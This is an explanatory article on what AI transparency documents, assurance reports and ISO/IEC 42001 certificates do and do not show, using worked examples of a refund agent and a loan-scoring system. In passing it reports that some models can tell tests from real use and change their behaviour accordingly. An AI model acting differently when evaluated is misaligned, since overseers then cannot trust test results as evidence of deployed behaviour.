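# What transparency and assurance reports can show about AI systems

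## What do transparency, assurance and compliance mean for an AI system?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence publish many documents to show that their systems behave well and meet the rules. Developers often release a model with a model card, a structured document that covers the model's intended use, test results and limitations. A supplier may hold a certificate for how it manages AI, sign a declaration that a product meets legal requirements, or hire an auditor. Outside groups score companies for openness or for following rules. Customers, regulators and investors rely on these documents, often with no way to examine the system themselves. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as a way to demonstrate that AI systems are trustworthy. How much a document demonstrates depends on its type, and the terms for the types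 overlap.

Transparency means giving the people concerned relevant information about an AI system or the organisation behind it. *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses nearly the same definition. What counts as relevant depends on the reader. A customer wants to know whether the system suits the job, while an auditor needs enough detail to judge it against requirements. A developer can be transparent even when the information is unfavourable, for example by admitting that its medical chatbot gets one dosage in ten wrong.

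Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, gained by checking evidence against stated criteria (the requirements or benchmarks for judging the claim). Compliance usually means that an organisation meets the rules that bind it, mostly laws and contracts.

Certifiers use a stricter vocabulary, taken from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). Conformity assessment is any procedure that determines whether a product, process, person, organisation or even a claim meets specified requirements. An audit is one such procedure, in which the auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. If the requirements are met, the maker can issue a statement saying so, called a declaration, or an independent body can issue one, called a certification. Neither carries a legal guarantee by itself. *Conformity assessment* does not define "conformity" or deal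 with compliance at all, so a reader who sees only the word "compliant" still has to find out which requirements it refers to.

Writers on AI use these terms less consistently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" mainly for after-the-fact examination of what a system produces, and "assurance" for continuing work that also covers how people built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for an examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims. Readers therefore learn little from the word "audited" about a report's scope, meaning the systems, versions, sites, activities and dates it covers.

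### The accounts, the opinion and the company's health

Company reporting offers a familiar comparison. Each year a company's management prepares and publishes accounts, which is transparency. An outside auditor examines the accounts and gives an opinion on them, which is assurance. A company can publish audited accounts and still be in poor financial health.

AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025) is Australia's version of the international standard on the aims of an audit. Under this standard, the auditor's opinion concerns whether management prepared the accounts, in all material respects, according to the applicable reporting framework. It does not assure that the company will remain viable or that management ran it efficiently. Even "reasonable assurance", the higher of the two levels that auditors offer, is less than certainty because most of the evidence behind the opinion is persuasive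 rather than conclusive.

Auditors also draw their conclusions from evidence up to the date of their report, and later events may still put the company out of business, as the *Auditor's Statement of Responsibilities* (2026) from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, explains. *Beyond debits and credits*, from Singapore's accountancy institute, ISCA, gives the example of an oil and gas firm that goes out of business shortly after a clean opinion because the price of crude has crashed. Both the accounts and the opinion were correct. Auditors do have to draw attention to serious doubts about whether a company can carry on, but warning about known doubts falls well short of predicting that the company will survive.

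Many readers expect a prediction anyway. Accountants call this the expectations gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what an auditor undertakes to do. The explanations in the UK government's *Appendix C to audit market study update paper* include confusion about the purpose of an audit and the fact that audits review the past while people worry about the future.

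For an AI developer, the model card corresponds to a company's accounts, an outside examiner's report to the auditor's opinion, and the system's conduct among real users to the company's health. The comparison is imperfect because accounts mostly describe a past year, whereas people who read about an AI system mostly want to know what it will do next. ISO and IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is truthful, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An examiner can verify that a model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests in a March test, but can at best find it plausible that the model will keep refusing them when customers use it.

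### The parts of an assurance claim

ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists the elements of any assurance engagement: three parties, a subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report with the conclusion. The responsible party is accountable for the subject, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users read the report. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party, but this can be a board that wants a check on its own managers.

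Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking test evidence to deployment decisions, works through a synthetic example of an AI agent that handles refunds. Suppose that a retailer runs a similar agent, which chats with customers and can send them money. The retailer is the responsible party. The subject is a particular version of the agent, with its instructions, tools and permissions. The criterion might be that the agent never pays out more than $100 on one order without a human's approval. The evidence is test results and payment logs. The examiner's conclusion might be that the agent met the criterion from March to May, and the intended reader might be the retailer's payment provider, which is mainly concerned about losses.

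By contrast, the claim "our refund agent is trustworthy" has a responsible party and a rough subject but no criterion, so no evidence could count for or against it. ICAEW want criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The refund case shows why completeness matters. If the retailer had set the limit per payment instead of per order, a customer could claim $90 three times on one order and the agent would still pass every check.

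### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify checks by the checker's interest in the thing being checked. In a first-party check, the organisation that makes or provides the thing examines it. In a second-party check, the examiner has an interest as a user, like a bank that inspects a software supplier before buying from it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

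Surprisingly, an outside consultant who works under the company's control counts as a first party, as does an investor in the product. Consumer protection regulators count as second parties because they represent users' interests. Kim and colleagues use a looser test, under which a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include a colleague from another department, whom ISO and IEC would class as a first party. An AI report labelled "third-party" may therefore come from within the company, so the label is worth checking.

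Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors with no stake in the result may be more credible than a company describing its own system, but may lack the company's inside access. An independent tester who sees only the public product may know less about its weak points than the engineers who built it.

### A ladder of claims

Claims about AI systems can be sorted into five levels of strength. The right-hand column applies each level to the retailer's refund agent.

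| Rung | Claim | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A document exists | The retailer has a written policy with a $100 limit |
| Process | The organisation followed a process | Staff reviewed the agent against the policy before launch |
| Tested property | Testers examined a property | The agent refused every over-limit request in a test of 500 |
| Deployed behaviour | The deployed system behaves that way | The live agent refuses such requests from real customers |
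| Avoided harm | The system and its safeguards avoid harm | Neither the retailer nor its customers lose money they should have kept |

Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish the claim at the next. A policy may exist, for example, without anyone having read it. Aviation regulators faced this problem long ago, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes their answer in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. To be sufficient under that standard, evidence must demonstrate the property in question under the conditions in which the claim applies, and it must hold up under review by someone other than the person who produced it.

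A careful process can still produce a poor system. Kim and colleagues assume, as most people do, that good process improves results, but they acknowledge that their framework does not establish a causal link and that doing so would take long studies across many fields. They examine both process and outcomes because each gives only partial evidence.

The refund agent is most likely to fail at the step from test to deployment. Suppose the testers used the bare model with a dummy payment tool. The retailer then connects the agent to its real order system, lets it read customers' emails and adds a second tool that issues goodwill credits without a limit. The 500 refusals are now evidence about a different system from the one in use. Srivastava distinguishes a model from a configured system, which includes the prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards around the model. Mathematical proofs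 have the same problem. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a formal argument can establish a property of a protocol under stated assumptions, but that someone must still show that the software version and settings in use match those assumptions.

Technical failures and harm do not always occur together. The agent might approve a $500 refund by mistake, but a separate check on the payment server blocks it and nobody loses anything. Or the agent might apply its limit correctly, but a customer who is owed $150 is harmed because they are left waiting for a human who never replies.

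For losses that do start with a failure, Srivastava uses a short formula:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

Every term refers to one configuration and one unit of use, such as a single request. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model wrongly approves an over-limit refund once in 1,000 requests and the average overpayment is $200. If the server check stops nine of every ten such errors, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $200, or two cents a request. Without the check it is twenty cents. Over a million requests, the retailer's expected loss is $20,000 with the check and $200,000 without it, though the model's test score is the same in both cases. Srivastava has not shown that the wider method improves anyone's decisions, but the formula itself is only the arithmetic of conditional probability. It shows that a test of the model gives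 only the first number, the error rate, and not the share of errors that get past the check or the average overpayment.

### Why AI makes the climb harder

A model can give different answers to the same request on different days, and a small change of wording can affect its answer more than it would a person's. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that systems may solve advanced problems but struggle with simpler ones, and that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world. The assessment's own press release, carried as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

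Systems also change after the review. Developers update models, engineers alter the surrounding software so that its settings no longer match those reviewed (configuration drift), and users make new kinds of requests. Even if the software stays the same, the statistical properties of its inputs can change, which ISO/IEC call data drift, as can the relationship between inputs and outputs, which they call concept drift. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Repeating the whole review after every update would be impractical, so Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. Adding a new payment tool would then invalidate only the evidence about payments.

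General-purpose models also have a wider range of uses than cars and aircraft, whose jobs are fairly well defined and known to their inspectors. The same model may draft contracts in one office and triage patients in another, through products its developer has never seen. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing developers first, since improvements there reach every product built on the model, but they accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments. A clinic's use of a model, for example, has to be assessed separately from the model itself.

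Publishing everything would not solve these problems, and publishing some of it would do harm. A full account of a model's safeguards would help people trying to break them, and developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to build biological or chemical weapons. Trade secrets and customers' data also limit what developers can publish. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors give full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, and release summaries or redacted versions to everyone else. This arrangement is sensible, but public readers can't tell whether something was left out because it had to be or because that suited the company. Brundage and colleagues also complain that public information seldom shows whether a company softened or held back negative findings.

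### Questions to put to any report

A reader without inside access can still get a long way with five questions.

1. What exactly does the organisation claim? The answer should fix the system, the version and the conditions of use, and it should sit on an identifiable rung of the ladder. "We have a safety policy" and "our system is safe" are four rungs apart.

2. Against what criteria? A named standard, a law or a numerical limit will do, provided that someone else could apply it and reach a similar answer. It matters as well who chose the criteria, and whether they did so before or after seeing the results.

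3. On what evidence? Interviews and policies support claims about process. Claims about behaviour need tests or records of use, and the system under test should match the one in service.

4. Who checked it? The useful details are the checker's relationship to the provider, and how much the provider let the checker see.

5. Until when does the conclusion hold? *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, asks for the changes or observations that should trigger a fresh assessment. Where a report has neither an end date nor such a list, the safest reading is that the conclusion held on the day of the check, and the next thing to find out is what has changed since.

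## What do AI standards require organisations to document and disclose?

An organisation that has to name the criteria it meets can cite a published standard. The main international standard for managing AI as a whole is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). It covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes it uses to set and pursue its objectives. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is India's edition, with the international wording unchanged.

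The standard's numbered clauses apply to every organisation that claims to conform. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk, but no organisation has to use all of them. Each organisation chooses the controls it needs for its own risks and gives its reasons in a Statement of Applicability. The word "shall" in a control therefore binds only organisations that have adopted that control. Annex B adds guidance on each control, which an organisation has to consider but can depart from without justifying that in the Statement.

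IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* finds that the standard gives little detail. That is a fair description of the controls, most of which are one sentence long. Annex B is much more detailed, but an organisation can replace it with its own methods.

### The six controls on documents and disclosure

| Control | What the organisation must do | Who receives something |
|---|---|---|
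| A.6.2.7 Technical documentation | Decide what each group needs, and supply it | Groups such as users, partners and supervisory authorities |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | No outsider by default |
| A.8.2 Information for users | Decide what users need, and supply it | Users |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Give outsiders a way to report harm | The organisation itself |
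| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Write a plan for telling users about incidents | Users, if an incident occurs |
| A.8.5 Information for interested parties | Work out its reporting duties and write them down | Whoever those duties cover, such as a regulator |

Technical documentation has the widest readership. A customer's engineers might get usage instructions, acceptable error rates and the technical assumptions behind them. A supervisory authority might get the design choices, details of the training data, test records and a list of changes since launch. The guidance also covers day-to-day operation, such as how staff would roll back a bad update. Because the organisation decides what each group needs, two firms with the same product could both conform and keep very different documentation.

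Event logs are records that a system makes automatically as it runs. An entry can include the date and time of use, the data that went in and any output outside the intended range. The organisation decides how long to keep the logs, subject to any law on retention. If it deletes them after a month, nobody can use them to check a claim about the previous year. This control gives outsiders no right to see the logs, though they are often the best evidence of how a system behaves in service.

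The guidance under A.8.2 suggests telling users the system's purpose, that it is AI, how and when to override it, how accurate it is, and any harms it may cause to particular demographic groups. It also suggests telling them about revisions to claims about the system's benefits. A vendor following this advice would have to correct an advertised time saving of 40% if it later measured 10%. The organisation should also document how it decides what to tell users and check that they can access the information.

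A.8.3, misleadingly titled "External reporting", concerns a channel through which outsiders report adverse impacts, such as unfair treatment, to the organisation, not the publication of reports. Its guidance is one sentence long and gives a member of the public harmed by the system no assurance of a reply. By contrast, the guidance for A.3.3, the channel through which staff and contractors raise concerns, covers anonymity, qualified investigators, protection from reprisals and a response within an appropriate time.

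Under control A.8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation needs a plan for telling users about incidents, including data breaches as well as faults in the AI itself. The standard sets no deadline and no threshold of seriousness, leaving both to laws and contracts. An auditor who finds the plan on file has confirmed only that it exists. To check whether users were told about a particular incident, the auditor would need to see the messages themselves.

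A.8.5 also requires less than its title suggests. ISO and IEC define an interested party broadly, as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. But the organisation only has to determine and document its obligations to report information to these parties. A company with no such obligations under law or contract could conform with a very short entry.

### Little of this has to be public

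Neither the six controls nor the numbered clauses require an organisation to publish anything. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, management must make its AI policy available to interested parties "as appropriate". An impact assessment examines a system's likely effects on people and society, and the organisation can share the results with parties it chooses. Internal audit results go to the relevant managers.

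Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) lists the documents that a conforming organisation typically keeps. These documents, which outsiders may never see, include risk and impact assessments, competence records, event logs, internal audit reports and the results of management reviews.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to two-person firms as well as multinationals, and to spam filters as well as medical systems, so a fixed list of required publications would suit few of them. The standard therefore lets each organisation choose the audience, the content and much of the timing of its disclosures. If a company announces that it is "transparent in line with ISO/IEC 42001", a reader can infer that it has a process for deciding whom to inform, but not that it informs the public.

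### A shared list of things to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792 (November 2025) is a taxonomy of information that organisations can choose to disclose about AI systems. It sorts these "information elements" into four levels. The right-hand column below applies the levels to a system that scores loan applicants.

| Level | Examples of elements | For a loan-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental disclosures | Effects on people who already struggle to get credit |
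| System | Intended purposes, precluded uses, functional limitations, logging, runtime measurements | "Do not use for business loans" |
| Model | Type of technology, features extracted from the input, computational costs, functional correctness | The model uses the ratio of debt to income |
| Dataset | Provenance, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | The data cover only people whom the lender approved in the past |

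The levels are separate because the things they describe can be used independently. SIST's *Information technology* (2024), the Slovenian standards body's printing of the draft, explains that developers can reuse a dataset unchanged in several systems, so it should have its own description. For example, a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so every model built on its records has the gap shown in the dataset row, whatever the model's own documentation covers.

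Some of the elements would help a reader judge whether a test result still applies. Configuration management, at system level, concerns which version and settings are in use. Another element is a comparison with alternative systems, which for a bank might be the paper scorecard its staff used before. A model that ranks 85% of applicants correctly is only a small improvement if the scorecard ranked 84% correctly.

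The published edition also has a clause on constraints on disclosure, which the 2024 draft lacked, though the draft did define confidential data as data that only a limited number of people can access and that are meant for restricted use. A lender would face such constraints because its records of past borrowers are personal, the model's formula may be a supplier's trade secret, and applicants who knew the exact weights could tailor their answers to them. The lender can still describe where the records came from and whom they leave out without releasing the records themselves. A shared list also helps, because a supplier can mark an element as withheld, so the buyer knows what to ask about.

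A taxonomy classifies information but doesn't set a minimum standard for performance. A supplier can report an accuracy of 60% or 99% under "functional correctness" and follow the taxonomy either way. SIST's draft doesn't make all four levels compulsory either. For a given system, all four "can be considered", and ISO's drafting rules use "can" for possibilities and "shall" for requirements. If a supplier follows ISO/IEC 12792, its customers therefore learn how it labels its information, but little about how much it gives them or how good the system is.

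Others can build requirements on the list. ISO and IEC say one of their aims is to provide a basis for standards specific to an industry, region or technology, which could make certain elements mandatory. An early statement of purpose from 2022, on the AI Standards Hub website, described possible forms for particular readers, each with a selection of elements, and compared them to Google's model cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes. The final edition has an annex of example templates. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Information technology* (2025), came into force on 1 December 2025 with no related EU directive or regulation listed.

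### Grades for different readers

IEEE 7001 (2021), from the engineers' association IEEE, sets grades for the transparency of autonomous systems, both physical ones like care robots and software like chatbots and diagnostic tools. It has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, which means no transparency, to 5.

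On the scale for users, level 1 provides general information about how the system works, with example situations. Level 2 provides interactive training material. At level 3, users can ask the system why it has just done something and get an answer. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

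Each group has its own scale because the groups need different information. Someone investigating a crash needs a detailed recording of what the vehicle sensed and did, which would be useless to a pedestrian at the kerb. A product can therefore earn a 4 for one group and a 1 for another, so a "transparency level" means very little unless the group is named. IEEE leaves the choice of level to whoever specifies or regulates the product. That choice gives an assessor a definite requirement to check, which ISO/IEC 12792 alone does not provide. The assessor should also test whether the explanations are accurate, since a fluent answer to "why did you do that?" can be wrong.

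### What a crosswalk can and can't show

Organisations often work with several frameworks at once. In the United States, a common one is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the federal standards agency. It groups its desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST also provides a crosswalk, a table that lists these outcomes beside related passages in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

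Many of the matches are close. The outcome Govern 4.3, on practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information, matches technical documentation and all four A.8 topics. Map 2.2, on documenting the limits of a system's knowledge and how people should oversee its output, matches technical documentation and information for users. The matches for Measure 2.4, on monitoring systems in production, include event logs.

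A match means only that two passages cover related topics. Measure 3.3 covers ways for end users and affected communities to report problems and appeal the system's outcomes. Its counterparts are information for users, incident communication and the reporting channel in A.8.3, none of which includes an appeal. A lender that recorded a complaint about a refused loan and did nothing more would still have the channel that A.8.3 calls for, but it would fall well short of Measure 3.3.

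Other rows are odd. The table matches Measure 2.1, on documenting test sets and metrics, with the communication of incidents, among other topics. It matches Measure 2.8, on transparency and accountability risks, with none of the A.8 topics. In one row, NIST titles the guidance on AI policy "Customers". The table works well as an index, but it doesn't prove that a company that has adopted one framework meets the other.

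Singapore's version is coarser. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) links ISO/IEC 42001 to AI Verify, a testing framework, and pairs the A.8 controls as a block with transparency checks 1.1 to 1.5. Technical documentation and event logs fall outside that block, so a reader who looked only under "transparency" would miss them. They are in a long row that also includes reproducibility, safety and human oversight.

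### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank licenses a loan-scoring system from a software firm. The system scores each applicant, and a loan officer makes the decision with the score on screen. The firm developed and tested the model on salaried people, but a third of the bank's applicants are self-employed.

The bank's own records begin with the supplier's documentation. Under the guidance on suppliers and customers, the software firm should tell the bank the limits within which its system is valid, and the bank should make sure it gets adequate documents. The next record is an impact assessment. ISO and IEC ask whether AI might prevent or improve access to loans, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has headings for the people directly affected, benefits and harms, system failures and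 foreseeable misuse. The self-employed belong under people directly affected, and a score that understates their ability to repay belongs under harms.

The bank also has to choose a measure of performance. One example in the guidance is the F1 score, which combines correct warnings with false alarms and misses. Suppose that in a trial the system correctly flags 80 people who would default, wrongly flags 40 who would have repaid, and misses 20 defaulters:

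F1 = (2 × 80) / (2 × 80 + 40 + 20) = 0.73

If the errors were the other way round, with 20 good borrowers flagged and 40 defaulters missed, F1 would still be 0.73. Applicants would much prefer this second system, but the bank might well prefer the first. The bank decides which measure to use and what value is good enough, so it should record its reasons and the number of each type of error.

Loan officers are the system's users, so under A.8.2 the bank would tell them what the score means, how accurate it is and when to override it. Most usefully, it would also tell them that the supplier never tested the model on self-employed people.

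An auditor can see far more than the officers can, including the supplier's file, the impact assessment, the trial results, the logs and the complaints. Part of the auditor's job is to trace facts from one document to the next. If the limit on salaried applicants appears in the supplier's file but not in the officers' instructions, the bank has kept good records but has a gap in its process for passing that information to the officers.

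The regulator's legal powers determine what it receives, and the bank should have worked these out beforehand under A.8.5. The material could include information about the training and test data, the reasons for choosing the algorithm, test records, known risks, the impact assessment and logs. The regulator may therefore learn a great deal that is never disclosed to the public.

Applicants have the weakest position. ISO and IEC list "AI users" and "AI subjects" as separate roles, and a person the system scores is a subject. The duty to inform users therefore doesn't cover an applicant unless she also uses the system, for example by applying through the bank's chatbot. The bank could decide that applicants are a group that needs documentation under A.6.2.7. The guidance also suggests checking whether people subject to a decision can understand the system's output. But an applicant who wants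 to know why the bank refused her has to rely mainly on the law. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons, and the bank would include that duty in its A.8.5 list. A bank that wanted to do more could tell every applicant that it uses a scoring system, which factors counted most and how to request a human review.

Suppose complaints come in through the A.8.3 channel, and the bank finds that the system has been scoring self-employed people too low for six months. With good logs, staff can identify every affected application. The incident plan under A.8.4 has to cover users, so the bank warns its loan officers to disregard those scores. For other people, the guidance only refers the bank to its existing obligations. Unless one of those obligations applies or the bank's plan goes further, the people it wrongly turned down may never hear about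 the error.

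## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show?

An organisation can itself declare that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, or it can pay an outside body to audit its management system and issue a certificate. Private certification bodies carry out these audits, as Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy research centre, explains. ISO does not issue certificates. Suppose the software firm behind the bank's loan-scoring system wants a certificate because its customers keep asking for one.

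### From scope to certificate

The firm starts by choosing a scope. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, guidance from an industry group, says the "organisation" under the standard can be a single department of a larger one. Our firm sells a loan-scoring system, a fraud detector and a customer-service chatbot. The standard allows it to put only loan scoring in scope, which it does because that team keeps the best records.

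The firm then assesses its risks and picks its controls. It has to compare those controls with the full list in Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked one it needs, and explain its choices in its Statement of Applicability. It might exclude the control on event logs because banks run the software on their own servers and keep their own logs. An auditor can challenge a weak reason, but can't insist on a control merely because it appears in the annex. The firm also has to audit itself and hold a management review before the external audit.

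The certification audit has two stages. Amtivo's *ISO 42001 Certification* page says that stage 1 checks readiness, scope and documents, and stage 2 checks how the management system works in practice. (Amtivo is the name that the British Assessment Bureau, a certifier, will take in 2027.) At our firm, the stage 1 auditor would read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability. At stage 2 she would interview developers and examine records. She might pick several model updates from the past year and ask for the test results, impact assessment and sign-off for each.

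She can't look at everything, so a good deal depends on the sample. Suppose that the firm skipped the impact assessment for 5% of its updates. If the auditor picks 20 updates at random, the chance that she sees none of the bad ones is:

0.95^20 = 0.36

With a sample of 60, the chance falls to about 5%. Auditors also use their judgement to look where they expect problems, so the real odds may be better. But on its certificate for Google's quality management system, EY CertifyPoint cites the limits of sampling and declines to express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

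The auditor records a nonconformity when she finds that the firm has not met a requirement. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, defines two grades. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. One update without a sign-off would probably be minor. Having no impact assessments would be major, and several minor failures against the same requirement can add up to a major one. The certifier can't issue a certificate until the firm has corrected any major nonconformity and the certifier has verified the correction. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the firm's plan to correct it. A newly certified firm may therefore still have known faults, which the certificate doesn't list.

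People who took no part in the audit make the final certification decision. The certificate then lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit at the end, as Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* describes for the company's own AI products. Unlike the original audit, surveillance audits cover only part of the management system. If our firm releases a new model two months after one, ten months could pass before an auditor looks at any record of it. A certifier can also suspend or withdraw a certificate, or reduce its scope, so a buyer should check that an old one is still valid.

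### Who checks the certifier

Nothing stops an unqualified company from selling certificates. Accreditation is meant to deal with this by having a national body assess the certifier and confirm that it is fit to certify against a particular standard. These bodies include UKAS in Britain, RvA in the Netherlands and ANAB in the United States. According to UKAS, accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 confirms that a certifier has the competence, impartiality and consistent approach that the work needs.

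BSI (2025), Britain's standards body and a large certifier, announced in November 2025 that it was the first body UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. In the release, which a trade site reposted as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI raises the prospect of a "wild west" of unaccredited audit providers. The concern is reasonable, though BSI has an interest in the comparison because it sells accredited audits.

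ISO/IEC (2025) added requirements specific to AI in ISO/IEC 42006, which certifiers use together with the general standard:

- **Experience.** Each auditor needs four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work involving AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and recent practice in auditing management systems.
- **Skills.** The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system.
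- **Independence.** A certifier can't advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Nor can it do their internal audits under another name, such as "inspection". It can't outsource the certification work either.
- **Access.** Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit the system properly without it, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access.

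The access rule is probably the most useful of these to an outside reader, because the certifier has to decide whether what it can see is enough and can't simply work around records that are withheld. The experience rule is weaker, because one year of work related to AI is enough to follow a discussion of test results but perhaps not to notice that the test was badly designed. Audit teams can bring in technical experts. ISO/IEC also allows team leaders to count information-security audits in place of AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication, since few people had done AI audits.

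The independence rule still lets certifiers sell some other services. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page offers training and a "pre-certification assessment" alongside certification. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier can teach public courses with generic content and check whether a client is ready for its audit, as long as it doesn't recommend specific solutions or use the check to justify a shorter audit.

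### What a valid certificate supports

A valid certificate is good evidence that an outside body examined the organisation's management system and found that it met the standard, within the stated scope and at the time of the audit. This is a claim about process, the second rung on the five-rung ladder of claims. The certificate is stronger evidence than a policy on a website, because the examiner has questioned staff and seen records that customers never will.

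The certificate does not show that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe. Suppose our firm decides that its model should rank 70% of applicants correctly, measures 71%, and records the result and its reasons for choosing that target. The auditor can confirm that the firm set a target, tested against it and would have acted on a failure. The certificate does not show whether 70% is good enough for the people applying for loans. Similarly, Bologa writes that certification doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias.

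A certificate also does not prove that the organisation obeys the law. The AIQI Consortium notes that the standard focuses on organisational practice, while the EU AI Act focuses on individual systems. European law also has its own route to a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

A certificate may be weak evidence even of a firm's processes when its management system is new. The AIQI Consortium thinks a newly formed company may be able to get certified before it is fully operational, if it can show evidence of suitable procedures, policies and governance. The consultancy E Com Security Solutions advertises on Amazon's online marketplace for cloud services that all its ISO/IEC 42001 clients passed at the first attempt, with projects "typically completed within 2 weeks". An advertised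 figure deserves some doubt, but if it is right, the auditors can have seen very little of the new procedures in use. An auditor could read a two-week-old incident plan, for example, but would learn almost nothing about how the firm handles incidents in practice.

What a certificate shows depends on its scope. A bank that buys our firm's chatbot gets no assurance from a certificate for loan scoring, even though both come from the same company. Some scopes are much wider. A-LIGN (2025), a certifier, issued a certificate to the software company Automation Anywhere for all the AI-based automation products it delivers to customers, including those that use language models from other suppliers. That certificate covers how Automation Anywhere manages the models it buys, but it can't cover how the suppliers trained them.

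Excluded controls are harder to spot. A certificate has to give the version of the Statement of Applicability on which it rests, but not the list of controls the organisation left out. Our firm excluded event logs, so a bank that sees the certificate would be wrong to assume that the firm can reconstruct a disputed score from six months ago. If the bank gets its own certificate for its use of AI, it can reasonably exclude the controls on developing models because it doesn't develop any, but its customers could easily think that someone had checked how the loan model was built. Readers can ask for the Statement itself to see which controls were excluded.

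### Three announcements from 2026

In July, Suprema, a South Korean maker of access-control equipment, announced a certificate for its use of AI in biometric authentication. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) names the product lines in scope and notes that an accredited third party did the audit. It also explains that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI rather than how well a product performs. A building manager who reads the article can tell that Suprema's face readers come under a certified management system, but would still need to ask how often the devices let in the wrong person.

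The same month, Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, announced certificates for AI management and information security "with zero non-conformances". According to iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026), the British Assessment Bureau awarded both after a combined audit. The auditors therefore found no failures in what they looked at. As the sampling arithmetic shows, a firm with some failures can get this result, and a small scope gives auditors less to find fault with. The article doesn't give the scope. A second company with a wider scope and two minor nonconformities might well be better run. According to the announcement, Dynascale has also "extended its certified practices" to all its recent products. Using the same practices for a product does not bring it within the certificate's scope, so a customer for one of those products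 should check whether the certificate covers it.

Dynascale describes its credentials as accredited, but UKAS accredits certifiers for one standard at a time, so the claim needs checking. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the British Assessment Bureau, dated 31 October, includes information security but not ISO/IEC 42001. That schedule is weak evidence about July 2026, because BSI announced the first UKAS accreditation for the AI standard only in November 2025. The first group in UKAS's pilot had seven certifiers, not including the Bureau, and another 12 were applying. The Bureau may have gained accreditation since then, and the schedule in force when it issued the certificate would show whether it had.

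Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology provider, made the strongest claim. In an October press release, carried as LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), it promised that certification lets clients "entirely bypass" reviews of the supplier that would otherwise take months. A certificate could reasonably shorten such a review, since the buyer no longer has to check for itself that the supplier assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. But it can't replace the review, because the bank in our example needs to know how the loan model treats self-employed applicants, and a certificate for the supplier's management system won't include that information.

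Companies don't always give readers enough information to assess a certificate. In *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI*, von Maltitz (2026) asks whether businesses can trust the AI that speaks to their customers, and offers his own company 1Stream's certificate as independent verification. He doesn't name the certifier or accreditor, or state the certificate's scope.

### Certificates held by AI developers

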